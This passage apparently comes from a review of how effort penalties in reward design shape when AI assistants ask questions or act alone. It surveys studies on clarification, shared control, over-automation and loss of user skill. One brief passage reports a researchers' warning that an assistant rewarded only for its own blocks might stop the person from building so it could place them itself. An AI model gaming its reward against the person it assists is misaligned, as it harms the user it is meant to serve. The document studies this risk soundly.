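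These thresholds change with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work. If its value falls from 0.2 to 0, LookOut must be 87.5% confident before opening the calendar. The model has no separate term for effort, because the values in the table already include the nuisance of a needless question or window. This makes the model flexible, but the values don't show how much of the difference between them comes from effort and how much from task success.

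### The value of a question

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents that can choose among many questions and actions. A question's *value of information* is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost *c*, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

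The lock example is a special case. The best action without asking is worth 0.6 and the best action after a perfect answer is worth 1, so the value of information is 0.4, the same limit as before. In the general version, a question can be worth nothing even when its answer is uncertain. If only one lock can arrive in time, the buyer's favourite colour doesn't affect the choice, so asking about it has no value.

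To apply the rule, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. It then simulates the possible answers to each question and estimates the probabilities again after each answer. Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games about animals and diseases, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games show where it fell short:

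| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

At the highest cost, the agent would have done better by asking no questions. The rule allows only questions with a positive expected net value, so the model had probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its probability estimates were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal.

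Zhang and colleagues tested an adapted version on customer-service tasks, and it did worse than unlimited asking. The average task score fell from 49.4 to 47.4, and attention cost rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.7 on a 100-point scale. Their version compared how much a question would reveal about the user's needs with an asking cost, so this wasn't a test of the original method. The result still suggests that the rule works only as well as the model's estimates allow.

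Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it needs no confidence threshold, but it still requires a value for *c*, and they assumed the values they used. They also penalized every question equally, whether it was the first or the tenth. They describe this as a first approximation and consider accurately modelling cognitive load an open problem.

### When the assistant has to infer the goal

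People often reveal what they want through their actions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built an assistant that sees the person's actions but not their goal. It assumes that the person acts fairly sensibly and updates its estimate of the goal after each action. It then chooses whichever response has the lowest expected cost to the person, including doing nothing.

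In one test, 12 students moved through a grid to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door at every step. The assistant tried to open the right door first. It reduced the number of doors people had to open by 51% to 55%, depending on the planning method, compared with 25% for an assistant that opened doors at random and 78% for one that knew the goal. These reductions are conservative because the baseline was a person who always took the best route. The assistant always opened a door, since its objective penalized opening the wrong one no more than leaving them all shut. A real person might find a series of wrong doors distracting, but the objective included no penalty for that.

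Another test used records of people opening and saving files. The assistant suggested three folders at a time and revised its suggestions as a simulated user moved through the folders. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 2.6 for the Windows default. The objective counted clicks but not the effort of reading the suggestions.

In *shared control*, a person and a machine steer the same device. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards pieces of food. The robot's cost function, *C*(*s*, *u*, *a*), depends on the situation and goal *s*, the person's input *u* and the robot's action *a*, so a designer could penalize every joystick movement. The researchers instead penalized distance to the target.

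Their robot can help before the goal is certain because it chooses the action with the lowest average cost across the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the carrot and 40% to the potato. If it moves left, the remaining cost is 3 for the carrot and 9 for the potato, an average of 5.4. If it moves forward, the remaining cost is 5 for either goal, so it moves forward. An older method waited until it had high confidence in one goal, and in the feeding task it helped only 31% of the time. With the new method, people reached their goals faster and used the joystick less, even though the objective did not directly penalize input.

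*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the *assistance game*, in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The paper treats the person as a partner who may choose to do extra work now to save effort or improve the result later. Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment, so it can't represent a person who deliberately teaches the assistant.

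In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that they have little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

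The example doesn't penalize effort, but the reward can depend on the person's actions, so a designer could add a penalty. The person would then demonstrate or explain only when the later benefit justified the effort. The robot could also learn how much the person dislikes interruptions, so the designer wouldn't have to fix the weight on effort in advance. However, the optimal solution assumes that the person and robot can coordinate perfectly, and real users may not know how an assistant will interpret their actions.

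### Several agents and one person

All of these models have only one assistant, but *c* is higher when other agents are waiting for the same person. In the lock example, *c* was 0.3 and the limit was 0.4. If answering the question also delays another agent, and that delay adds 0.2, *c* rises to 0.5, which is above the limit, so the assistant should guess.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) replace the single cost *c* with four costs: one for each period a task is unfinished, each search for the missing information, each question submitted and each answer given. Separating the last two matters because an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, in which case the person has been interrupted but doesn't have to reply.

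The model also shows when an agent should stop searching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% if the first fails, and the third 10% if both fail. At some point, asking becomes the better choice. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask earlier, since it can keep working while it waits.

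Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, because the best order depends on all the waiting questions. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its total penalty averaged 0.07% above the minimum possible and was 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules. The model assumes the agents know the probabilities and penalties in advance, so the results measure the benefit of coordination under favourable conditions.

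### Choosing the effort weight

Wages are the easiest way to price effort. For someone who earns $60 an hour, a question that takes 30 seconds costs 50 cents. If the assistant has a 20% chance of making a $40 mistake, a question that would prevent it is worth $8, so the assistant should ask. If the mistake would cost only $2, the question is worth 40 cents, so the assistant should guess. But pricing by wage treats all minutes equally, including those that break a person's concentration, and it can't be used for a retired person's time.

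*Stated preferences* can cover strain as well as time. LookOut let users enter values for each outcome or set the probabilities at which it should ask or act, and Horvitz and Apacible's users put prices on interruptions. But few people know whether they want a calendar to open at 80% or 90% certainty. To make the choice more concrete, a developer could show people two finished sessions, one with more questions and a better result, and ask which they prefer.

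*Observed choices* can show how much effort matters to people without requiring them to put a number on it. If someone answers a question that would improve the result by 0.4 but skips one that would improve it by 0.2, they probably value the effort of answering at between 0.2 and 0.4. LookOut learned the best time to offer help by recording how long users spent on a message before they scheduled a meeting. Javdani and colleagues explain how a robot can learn a person's costs from demonstrations, by assuming that people are exponentially less likely to take a more costly route. But someone who skips a question may not have noticed it, or may have misjudged its importance. Similarly, METR's first trial left it unclear why developers kept using AI that slowed them down.

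None of these methods will produce one weight that suits everybody. Suppose answering the lock question lowers one buyer's payoff by 0.3 and another's by 0.5. The average is 0.4, exactly the limit, so asking and guessing score the same for an assistant that uses it. If the assistant asks both buyers, the second gets 0.5 instead of the 0.6 from a guess. If it guesses for both, the first gets 0.6 instead of the 0.7 from a question. A more accurate average wouldn't help, because either policy leaves one buyer 0.1 worse off than the other policy would.

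Real users differ in this way. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) tested an earlier version of the robot. People finished faster with less input, but their ratings were mixed because some valued control more than speed. Preferences also depended on the task in the 2017 experiments, where people preferred the more active assistance for the difficult feeding task but had no clear preference when grasping objects. Some students in Fern and colleagues' door game always took the same route, regardless of which doors the assistant opened. The weight for one person also changes during the day, as LookOut's thresholds did when the user was concentrating.

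Zhang and colleagues therefore report task success and attention cost separately, along with the weight at which two policies are equally good. This is the right way to compare assistants, but a working assistant still has to act on some weight. LookOut set a reasonable example by combining default values, settings that users could change and timing learned from their behaviour. Learning a separate weight for every person and situation would be more precise, but if the assistant had to ask people to compare sessions or rate interruptions, it would use up some of the effort it was meant to save.

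## How do effort penalties change trained assistants?

When developers train an assistant with an effort penalty, the result depends heavily on how they design the reward. A fixed penalty for every interaction tends to discourage useful questions along with useless ones. Rewards that distinguish between the two have done better, though mostly with simulated users.

### Grading each question by effort

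Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an agent for coding and web research. They started with detailed tasks and had a language model shorten each one to a vague request. Coding tasks shrank from 194 words to 11 on average. The agent saw only the vague request, while a simulated user had the full description and graded each of the agent's questions:

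- *Low effort*: the full description contains the answer.
- *Medium effort*: the description doesn't contain the answer, so the user thinks about it and then says "I don't know".
- *High effort*: the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or searching the code.

The agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, and the agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. The total reward also includes a task score and a reward for following the user's preferences, such as getting one question at a time. Leaving preferences aside, an agent that scores 0.6 on the task after one low-effort question receives 0.65. If it also asks a high-effort question, such as asking the user to track down the faulty function, it receives 0.1. The training formula limits each total to between 0 and 1, so an agent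 that scores zero on the task loses nothing more by asking high-effort questions.

The table shows results for a coding task in which the agent had to find the functions that needed changing. The effort score is the percentage of sessions that required only low effort from the user. A session does not count as low effort if the agent asks even one harder question, or if it asks nothing and gets the answer wrong.

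| Rewards used in training | Task score | Effort score | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

In programming, adding the effort reward to the task and preference rewards doubled the effort score, from 37.8 to 75.6, and raised the task score from 53.4 to 56.3. Training on the task reward alone did just as well on the task, so the effort reward apparently made up for a loss caused by the preference reward rather than making the agent a better programmer. In web research, the effort reward raised the effort score only from 44.8 to 47.7.

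The agent also asked more questions as training went on, rising from an average of 0.5 per session to 1.2. Most of the new questions were low-effort ones, which carried no penalty and helped the agent find the right functions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined. By the end of training, the agent asked at least one question in every session that began with a vague request, up from half of such sessions, but it still rarely asked when the request was detailed.

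Preliminary experiments show what each part of the reward did:

| Reward | Questions per session | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties eliminated nearly all the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones, even though good questions carried no penalty. The agent had presumably learned to avoid asking questions in general. The small bonus brought back some of the good questions without adding bad ones.

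### Why a charge per interaction failed

A simpler objective, *R* − *w* · *U*, subtracts the same penalty for every interaction. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried it on an agent that plays guessing games, in which it works out an unknown arithmetic function by testing inputs, identifies a hidden entity, or explains the twist behind a strange story. *U* counts the answers the agent submits, because the user has to respond to each one.

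Higher values of *w* reduced the number of submissions but also made the agent worse at the games. Some loss is normal when an objective trades success for lower effort. Disappointingly, none of the weights tested made the agent better at using the user's help, so every reduction in submissions came with worse performance.

Yao and colleagues blame the reward, which penalizes the agent for an interaction without showing it how to use the next one better. The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose asking a question would raise a skilled agent's chance of success from 40% to 80%, but an untrained agent's only to 45% because it uses the answer poorly. If success is worth 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the untrained agent loses 0.05 on average by asking, so training discourages questions before the agent has learned to benefit from them.

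Sun and colleagues found that letting their agent ask questions brought no improvement until they had trained it. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask for missing information in maths problems. After the first stage, in which it only imitated examples, the model would ask for a missing equation, receive it, and then carry on as though it were still missing. In the second stage, rewarding only correct answers produced an accuracy of 27.5%. Adding a reward for using fewer turns lowered accuracy to 25.1%, because the model committed to answers too early.

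A penalty for mistakes, like a penalty for effort, can teach an assistant to avoid acting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan. It earned one point for each correct block and lost one for each wrong block. Under a standard training method, its early attempts were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

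These experiments don't rule out every per-interaction penalty, because Yao and colleagues show results for only three penalty weights and count only submitted answers. A penalty might work better if developers introduced it after the agent had learned to use what people tell it.

### Penalising a pattern of behaviour

Yao and colleagues then set *w* to zero and instead trained the agent in two stages. The first stage used examples, written by GPT-4o, of an agent that tracks its guesses, revises them when new evidence contradicts them, and plans its remaining turns. The second stage used reinforcement learning with two small penalties.

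The first penalty applies when the agent involves the user twice in a row. For example, an agent is penalized for guessing again immediately after a wrong answer, but not if it tests another input first. The second penalty applies when the agent fails without using all its turns, usually because it has used up its text allowance on long reasoning. Each turn then loses λ(*T* − *T′*)/*T′*, where *T* is the number of turns allowed and *T′* the number used. With λ = 0.01 and 15 turns allowed, an agent that fails after five turns loses 0.02 per turn, and one that fails after ten loses 0.005.

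The table compares versions of the larger of their two models trained with and without these penalties.

| Game | Score without penalties | Score with penalties | User-involving actions without penalties | User-involving actions with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown function | 71.8 | 69.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Hidden entity | 56.1 | 65.9 | 53% | 19% |
| Story twist | 8.1 | 11.3 | 87% | 29% |

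The penalties greatly reduced the proportion of actions that involved the user, and the score fell in only one game. But they didn't remove the trade-off between involving the user less and scoring well. In the function game, making the first penalty ten times larger lowered the proportion from 24% to 21% and the score from 73.1 to 66.7.

The reduction in effort may also be smaller than it looks. A proportion can fall because the agent takes more actions of other kinds, and in two of the games those actions include yes-or-no questions, which Yao and colleagues class as interactions with the environment. If a person had to answer them, the new agent might require more effort from the user than the old one.

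### Charging for text over later turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, charge for the amount of text a user reads and writes, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Their reward is task success plus

−min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

where an LLM judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty can't exceed 1. If λ were 0.0005, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would lose 0.5, and conversations of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would both lose 1. Beyond the cap, the assistant has no incentive to be brief. The formula also charges the same for reading a word as for writing one, although writing usually takes longer.

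The more important idea is to score a reply by what happens after it. The reward for each possible reply is the average score of continuations in which a simulated user carries on the conversation for a few turns. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses the details and supplies code, while another asks about them. If only the reply itself is scored, the question gets no credit for task success because it contains no code. With two or three simulated turns added, the question scores much higher because the user's answer leads to working code.

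In simulated document writing, training this way reduced the assistant's text from 2,490 to 2,000 tokens per conversation and brought the documents closer to the intended ones. A version that scored replies immediately, with the same mix of task success, length and engagement, did worse. So an effort penalty can work badly simply because the assistant is penalized for a question before it gets credit for the benefit.

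### Rewarding useful questions

Chen and colleagues' full reward combines the number of turns with a judgement of how helpful the questions were. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns a base amount *S*, and if the model asked questions, it also earns

*S* · (5 − *n*)/4 · *H*

where *n* is the number of turns with questions, up to a maximum of five, and *H* is an LLM judge's rating of their helpfulness from 0 to 1. If *S* is 1 and the judge gives full marks, a correct answer earns 2 after one turn of questions, 1.5 after three and 1 after five. Without any questions, it also earns 1.

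Combining the helpfulness rating with the turn count worked better than using the turn count alone or no extra reward. Accuracy reached 32.7%, and conversations averaged 1.8 turns. With only the helpfulness rating, the average rose to 2.6 turns.

However, this formula gives a bonus for asking questions, and the bonus shrinks with each turn. A model that can already answer correctly never loses reward by asking a question first, and may double it. When the request is clear, only a low helpfulness rating discourages the model from asking. The formula also doesn't count effort when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after five turns of questions earns the same as one given immediately.

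Chen and colleagues tested whether their model could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and Wu and colleagues had used the same test:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before Wu and colleagues' training | 16% | 10% |
| The same model after their training | 53% | 28% |
| Chen and colleagues' trained model | 49% | 29% |

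Both trained models detected ambiguity about three times as often as the untrained ones, but they also asked far more needless questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are and how much a needless question bothers the user.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a clarifier, that works alongside a customer-service agent and decides whether to ask the user a question. The reward for a question is how much the answer changes the average log probability the clarifier assigns to the tokens describing the user's true goal. The reward for not asking is zero. If the typical probability of a token rises from 20% to 25%, the reward is ln(0.25/0.20), or 0.22. If the answer is a distraction and the probability falls from 20% to 18%, the reward is −0.11.

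Before training, the clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent succeeded on 14.9% of tasks, slightly less than the 15.4% without a clarifier. After training, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent succeeded on 17.8%. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. It seems to have stopped asking questions whose answers didn't help. But the reward doesn't penalize user effort, so a question that helps even slightly still scores higher than not asking. A developer could fix this by subtracting a penalty for each question, as in the value-of-information rule.

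One of their comparisons is hard to explain. They also trained a version on the probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it, and the agent's success rate was only 12.8%. Training compares several candidate questions for the same moment in a conversation, so subtracting the same number from each doesn't change which is best. The two versions should have learned nearly the same thing, unless they scored silence differently. Part of the gap may therefore be chance variation between training runs, as may part of the gain from 15.4% to 17.8%.

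### Saving effort without charging for it

An assistant can also save people effort by getting better at the task. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, trained a model to choose what questions to ask when looking things up. At a given point in a task, the model proposed several questions, and the researchers continued the task to the end from each one. Training favoured the questions that led to all the necessary evidence soonest.

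They then used the model in a customer-service agent without further training. In one conversation, a customer wanted a different size of boots but couldn't give the order number or an email address. The untrained version asked for these sixteen times. The trained version used the customer's name and ZIP code to find the account, then found the order in the store's records. Over 25 retail tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 34%, or from 12% to 32% with a different prompt. Customers didn't take detectably fewer turns than with the untrained version, so they got more done for about the same effort.

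Laidlaw and colleagues took a similar approach to their building problem. Their successful assistant learns to predict the house plan and the person's next move, then searches for the most helpful action. The setting is an assistance game, so a correct block counts the same whether the person or the assistant places it. With this assistant, a simulated builder needed 179 actions instead of 245 and completed slightly more of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only four actions.

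The researchers had also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### What the rewards measure

The methods differ in what they charge for, when the charge applies and who estimates it:

| Method | What the reward charges for or favours | When it applies | Who or what estimates it |
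|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Charges for medium- and high-effort questions | For each question | Simulated user |
| Yao and colleagues | Charges for involving the user twice in a row and for failing early | During the session, or after an early failure | Fixed rules |
| Wu and colleagues | Charges for text, favours engagement | Over simulated later turns | Token count and LLM judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Favours few, helpful questions | At the end, if the answer is correct | Turn count and LLM judge |
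| Deng and colleagues | Favours informative answers | After each answer | The clarifier, using the true goal |
| Levy and colleagues | Favours finding the evidence sooner | Over the rest of the task | Fixed rule, using the known evidence |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Favours progress by either player | At each step | Fixed rule, using the house plan |

Fixed rules take little compute and give consistent scores. A simulated user can also rate how hard each question is, but those ratings are themselves model-generated. Sun and colleagues' agent had an effort score of 74.9 when GPT-4o played the user and 89.5 when GPT-5 did. Deng, Levy and Laidlaw and their colleagues avoid such ratings by using information the assistant doesn't have, such as the user's true goal. Developers rarely have that information for real conversations, so these methods depend on prepared tasks.

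None of the rewards directly penalizes repairs made after the session or work passed to a colleague. Training on them discourages mistakes that lower the task score, but a mistake that takes five minutes to fix can lower the score as much as one that takes a week.

### Tests with real people

Yao, Deng, Levy and their respective colleagues measured effort only with simulated users or environments. The other four groups also tested their assistants with people.

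In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with the new AI assistant, with an imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human. People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Block counts leave out the effort of watching the assistant for mistakes, but the ratings suggest that people found the help worthwhile.

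Wu and colleagues ran the largest study, in which 201 crowd workers each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those with the trained assistant spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model and were 17.6% more satisfied. They also spent 15.6% less time than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether the trained assistant would have let people finish in fewer.

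Chen and colleagues' study is weaker evidence. Eight members of their research group compared the trained model with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 52% of comparisons and the original in 20%. Every problem was missing a piece of information, so asking for it was always the right choice.

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to work on coding tasks with three agents. They rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of cases, they thought the trained agent asked about the right number of questions. But the study didn't include the version trained without the effort reward, so the improvement could have come from the task or preference rewards. The other three studies also don't compare assistants that differ only in whether their reward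 covers effort.

The trained agent also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, despite a 0.5 penalty for each one in training. The simulated user rated a question as easy whenever the full task description contained the answer. A real person has to find the answer in that description and understand it well enough to reply. Some participants complained that the agent kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

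## Do effort terms encourage over-automation?

An assistant over-automates when it acts alone even though asking, showing or leaving the work to the person would have served that person better. An effort term could encourage this because the best possible result on that term is zero human effort, which the assistant can achieve by doing the whole task itself. Whether it does depends on what else the objective includes.

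### Leaving out a cost

In the lock example, the assistant should ask which model fits. If the developer omits the cost of replacing a wrong lock from the objective, the assistant guesses instead.

Over 100 such purchases, asking takes 30 units of effort from the buyers. An assistant that guesses correctly 80% of the time buys 20 wrong locks, and each one loses a unit of success and takes a unit of effort to repair, for a total loss of 40 units. If the objective leaves out repair effort, the loss from guessing is only 20 units, and guessing looks better than asking.

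A developer can also make the opposite mistake and undercount the effort of answering questions. Suppose the assistant's guesses are right 90% of the time, so guessing loses 20 units, while asking loses 30. The developer sets a penalty of 0.1 per question, which covers the typing but not weighing the options or getting back to other work. Under that objective, asking loses only 10 units, so the assistant asks when it should guess.

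| Chance the guess is right | What the objective counts | Loss from asking, as counted | Loss from guessing, as counted | Assistant's choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Everything | 30 | 40 | Ask | Ask |
| 80% | Everything except repair | 30 | 20 | Guess | Ask |
| 90% | Everything | 30 | 20 | Guess | Guess |
| 90% | Only a third of the effort of answering | 10 | 20 | Ask | Guess |
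| 80% | No repair, and a third of the effort of answering | 10 | 20 | Ask | Ask |

In the last row, the assistant makes the right choice only because the two mistakes cancel out.

So an effort term isn't inherently biased towards automation. In practice, though, developers are more likely to leave repairs out of it than questions, because software can log a question when the assistant asks it, but the buyer may not discover the wrong lock until a week later.

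An overconfident assistant can still guess when it should ask, even if its objective counts the right losses. If it estimates that it is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%, it predicts an average loss of 20 units from guessing, but the actual average is 40. Training can also bias the assistant against asking. Sun and colleagues' penalties for bad questions also removed most of the good ones.

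### Charging for mistakes made without asking

One remedy is to count a wrong guess as user effort. When Sun and colleagues evaluate their agents, they class a session as high-effort if the agent gets a vague request wrong without having asked anything, because the user then has to find and correct the error.

However, the training reward they describe doesn't include this rule. It penalizes only the questions the agent asks, so a wrong guess lowers the task score but adds no effort penalty. Adding the rule would have done little to discourage guesses that fail completely, because the total reward can't fall below zero.

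The rule also depends on whether the agent asked a question, even though the effort of a repair depends on the mistake. If an agent asks one easy question and then gets the answer wrong, the session counts as low-effort, although the user has the same error to fix. It would be better to count the expected repair effort after every wrong answer, with more for errors that take longer to correct.

The trained agent kept asking questions when requests were vague, even without the rule in its reward. Participants in the user study more often complained that GPT-5 and the untrained model asked too few questions. An agent trained with an effort term can therefore still ask many questions when the task is hard to complete without them and the term doesn't penalize easy ones.

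### Control over the work

Even if a developer counted every minute a person spent answering, checking and repairing, that person could still lose control over the work, the skill to do it or an understanding of the result.

Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, compared two assistants built into Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to carry out the whole task from a written request. The other gave illustrated instructions and automated only simple steps, and only when the user chose to run them. Twenty people, all new to Figma, used both assistants in both programs, in varying order.

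| | Full automation | Guidance with some automation |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished the Sheets task | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the Figma task | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the Sheets task completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma task completed | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy on the completed part, Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Accuracy on the completed part, Figma | 5% | 40% |
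| Trial-and-error attempts | 192 | 89 |

Most participants felt more in control with the guided assistant (18 in Sheets and 16 in Figma), and 16 said it helped them learn the steps.

These results are only limited evidence against automation. The researchers designed the automated assistant to fail sometimes, as real products do, for example by colouring an entire spreadsheet when the user wanted only the values above 40 in one column. Nobody finished a task with it, so people may have disliked the failures more than the automation. About three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts involved undoing its mistakes, effort that a complete effort term would count. The study is therefore better evidence for counting repair effort than for valuing control in its own right.

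Robots that help people with disabilities provide a better test, because the automation in these experiments did save effort. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports on ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm to fetch objects from shelves over three weeks. One randomly assigned group clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it, while the other steered the arm by hand. The first group was faster and gave fewer commands, but its average satisfaction was 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.19 for the other group.

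With so few people, a gap of 0.19 could easily be chance, and the automated group scored higher on the part of the scale that covers self-esteem. Still, an obvious saving in effort brought no visible gain in satisfaction. When the arm needed more clicks, satisfaction fell sharply in the automated group but only slightly in the manual group, possibly because people forgive their own clumsiness more easily than a machine's. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, a 2023 review, also cites research in which autonomous robots reduced the effort of daily activities without a significant difference in satisfaction.

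In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) found a similar lack of enthusiasm for automation when they studied a robot that feeds people. Ten people with limited mobility tried the robot, and eight more watched videos of it. In the least automated version, the person chose how the fork picked up the food, how it approached the mouth and when. Other versions automated one of these choices. People did not clearly prefer these versions, but they had little reason to, because automating a single choice hardly reduced the effort.

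Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured the feeling of control directly. Their robot arm combined the directions chosen by the person and the machine:

movement = α · robot's command + (1 − α) · person's command

At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot sets the direction. In a test with 24 people, higher values of α produced shorter paths to the object but made people feel less in control. Shorter paths tended to come with a weaker feeling of control (correlation 0.52), but in some trials the arm took nearly the shortest path and the person still felt reasonably in control.

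Who sets up the robot also seems to matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that the user had programmed largely preserved the sense of control, even though it acted alone. People wanted more direct control when the risk was high, such as when the robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. An assistant may therefore be able to preserve the user's sense of control by agreeing on instructions at the start, without asking for approval at every step.

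### Skill and understanding

An effort term favours giving an answer over a hint, because a hint leaves the person more work. That can be the wrong choice for someone trying to learn.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. One of two groups could get solutions from GPT-5 in a sidebar while working on a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve unaided. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as giving up.

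| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by the group without AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by the group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably overstates the harm because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six.

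In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted hints or explanations may have been more motivated, although the groups had similar scores at the start.

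The group without AI had also just practised on 11 problems, so the AI group's lack of practice could explain much of the gap. That would still matter to a student, but it is a weaker claim than saying AI damages people's ability to think. The researchers also tested people only minutes after they lost the assistant.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people requested AI help more often when it was easier to get. This suggests that making help easier to get can itself reduce independent practice. People who requested help also did worse once it was gone, but this is only an association, since people who struggle have more reason to ask for help.

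Other experiments have found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a task did no worse on follow-up questions they answered without it, and participants with less education did slightly better. The questions came immediately afterwards and covered the same task, so the results don't show whether people could have done a new task.

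*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results. One study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. Another found benefits during use, but neither a later loss of skill nor any learning that carried over. The review cautions that the recent experiments alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill. There is good evidence that people can perform worse immediately after AI has replaced their practice, but much less about what happens over years.

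Checking is an especially important skill because people need it to catch an assistant's mistakes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving teams a checking tool in random order and testing over time how well their members work without it. Training some teams separately could show whether replacing the lost practice keeps their checking skills from declining. The long-run effect on people's ability to detect errors has not been measured.

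A developer could count some loss of skill as future effort. Suppose an assistant saves an analyst 20 minutes on a monthly report for 11 months. In the twelfth month the assistant is unavailable, and the analyst takes two hours longer than before because she is out of practice. Delegating still saves 100 minutes over the year, which may be worthwhile for a routine report. But if a nurse can no longer check a drug dose during an outage, the extra minutes may be a poor measure of the harm to a patient.

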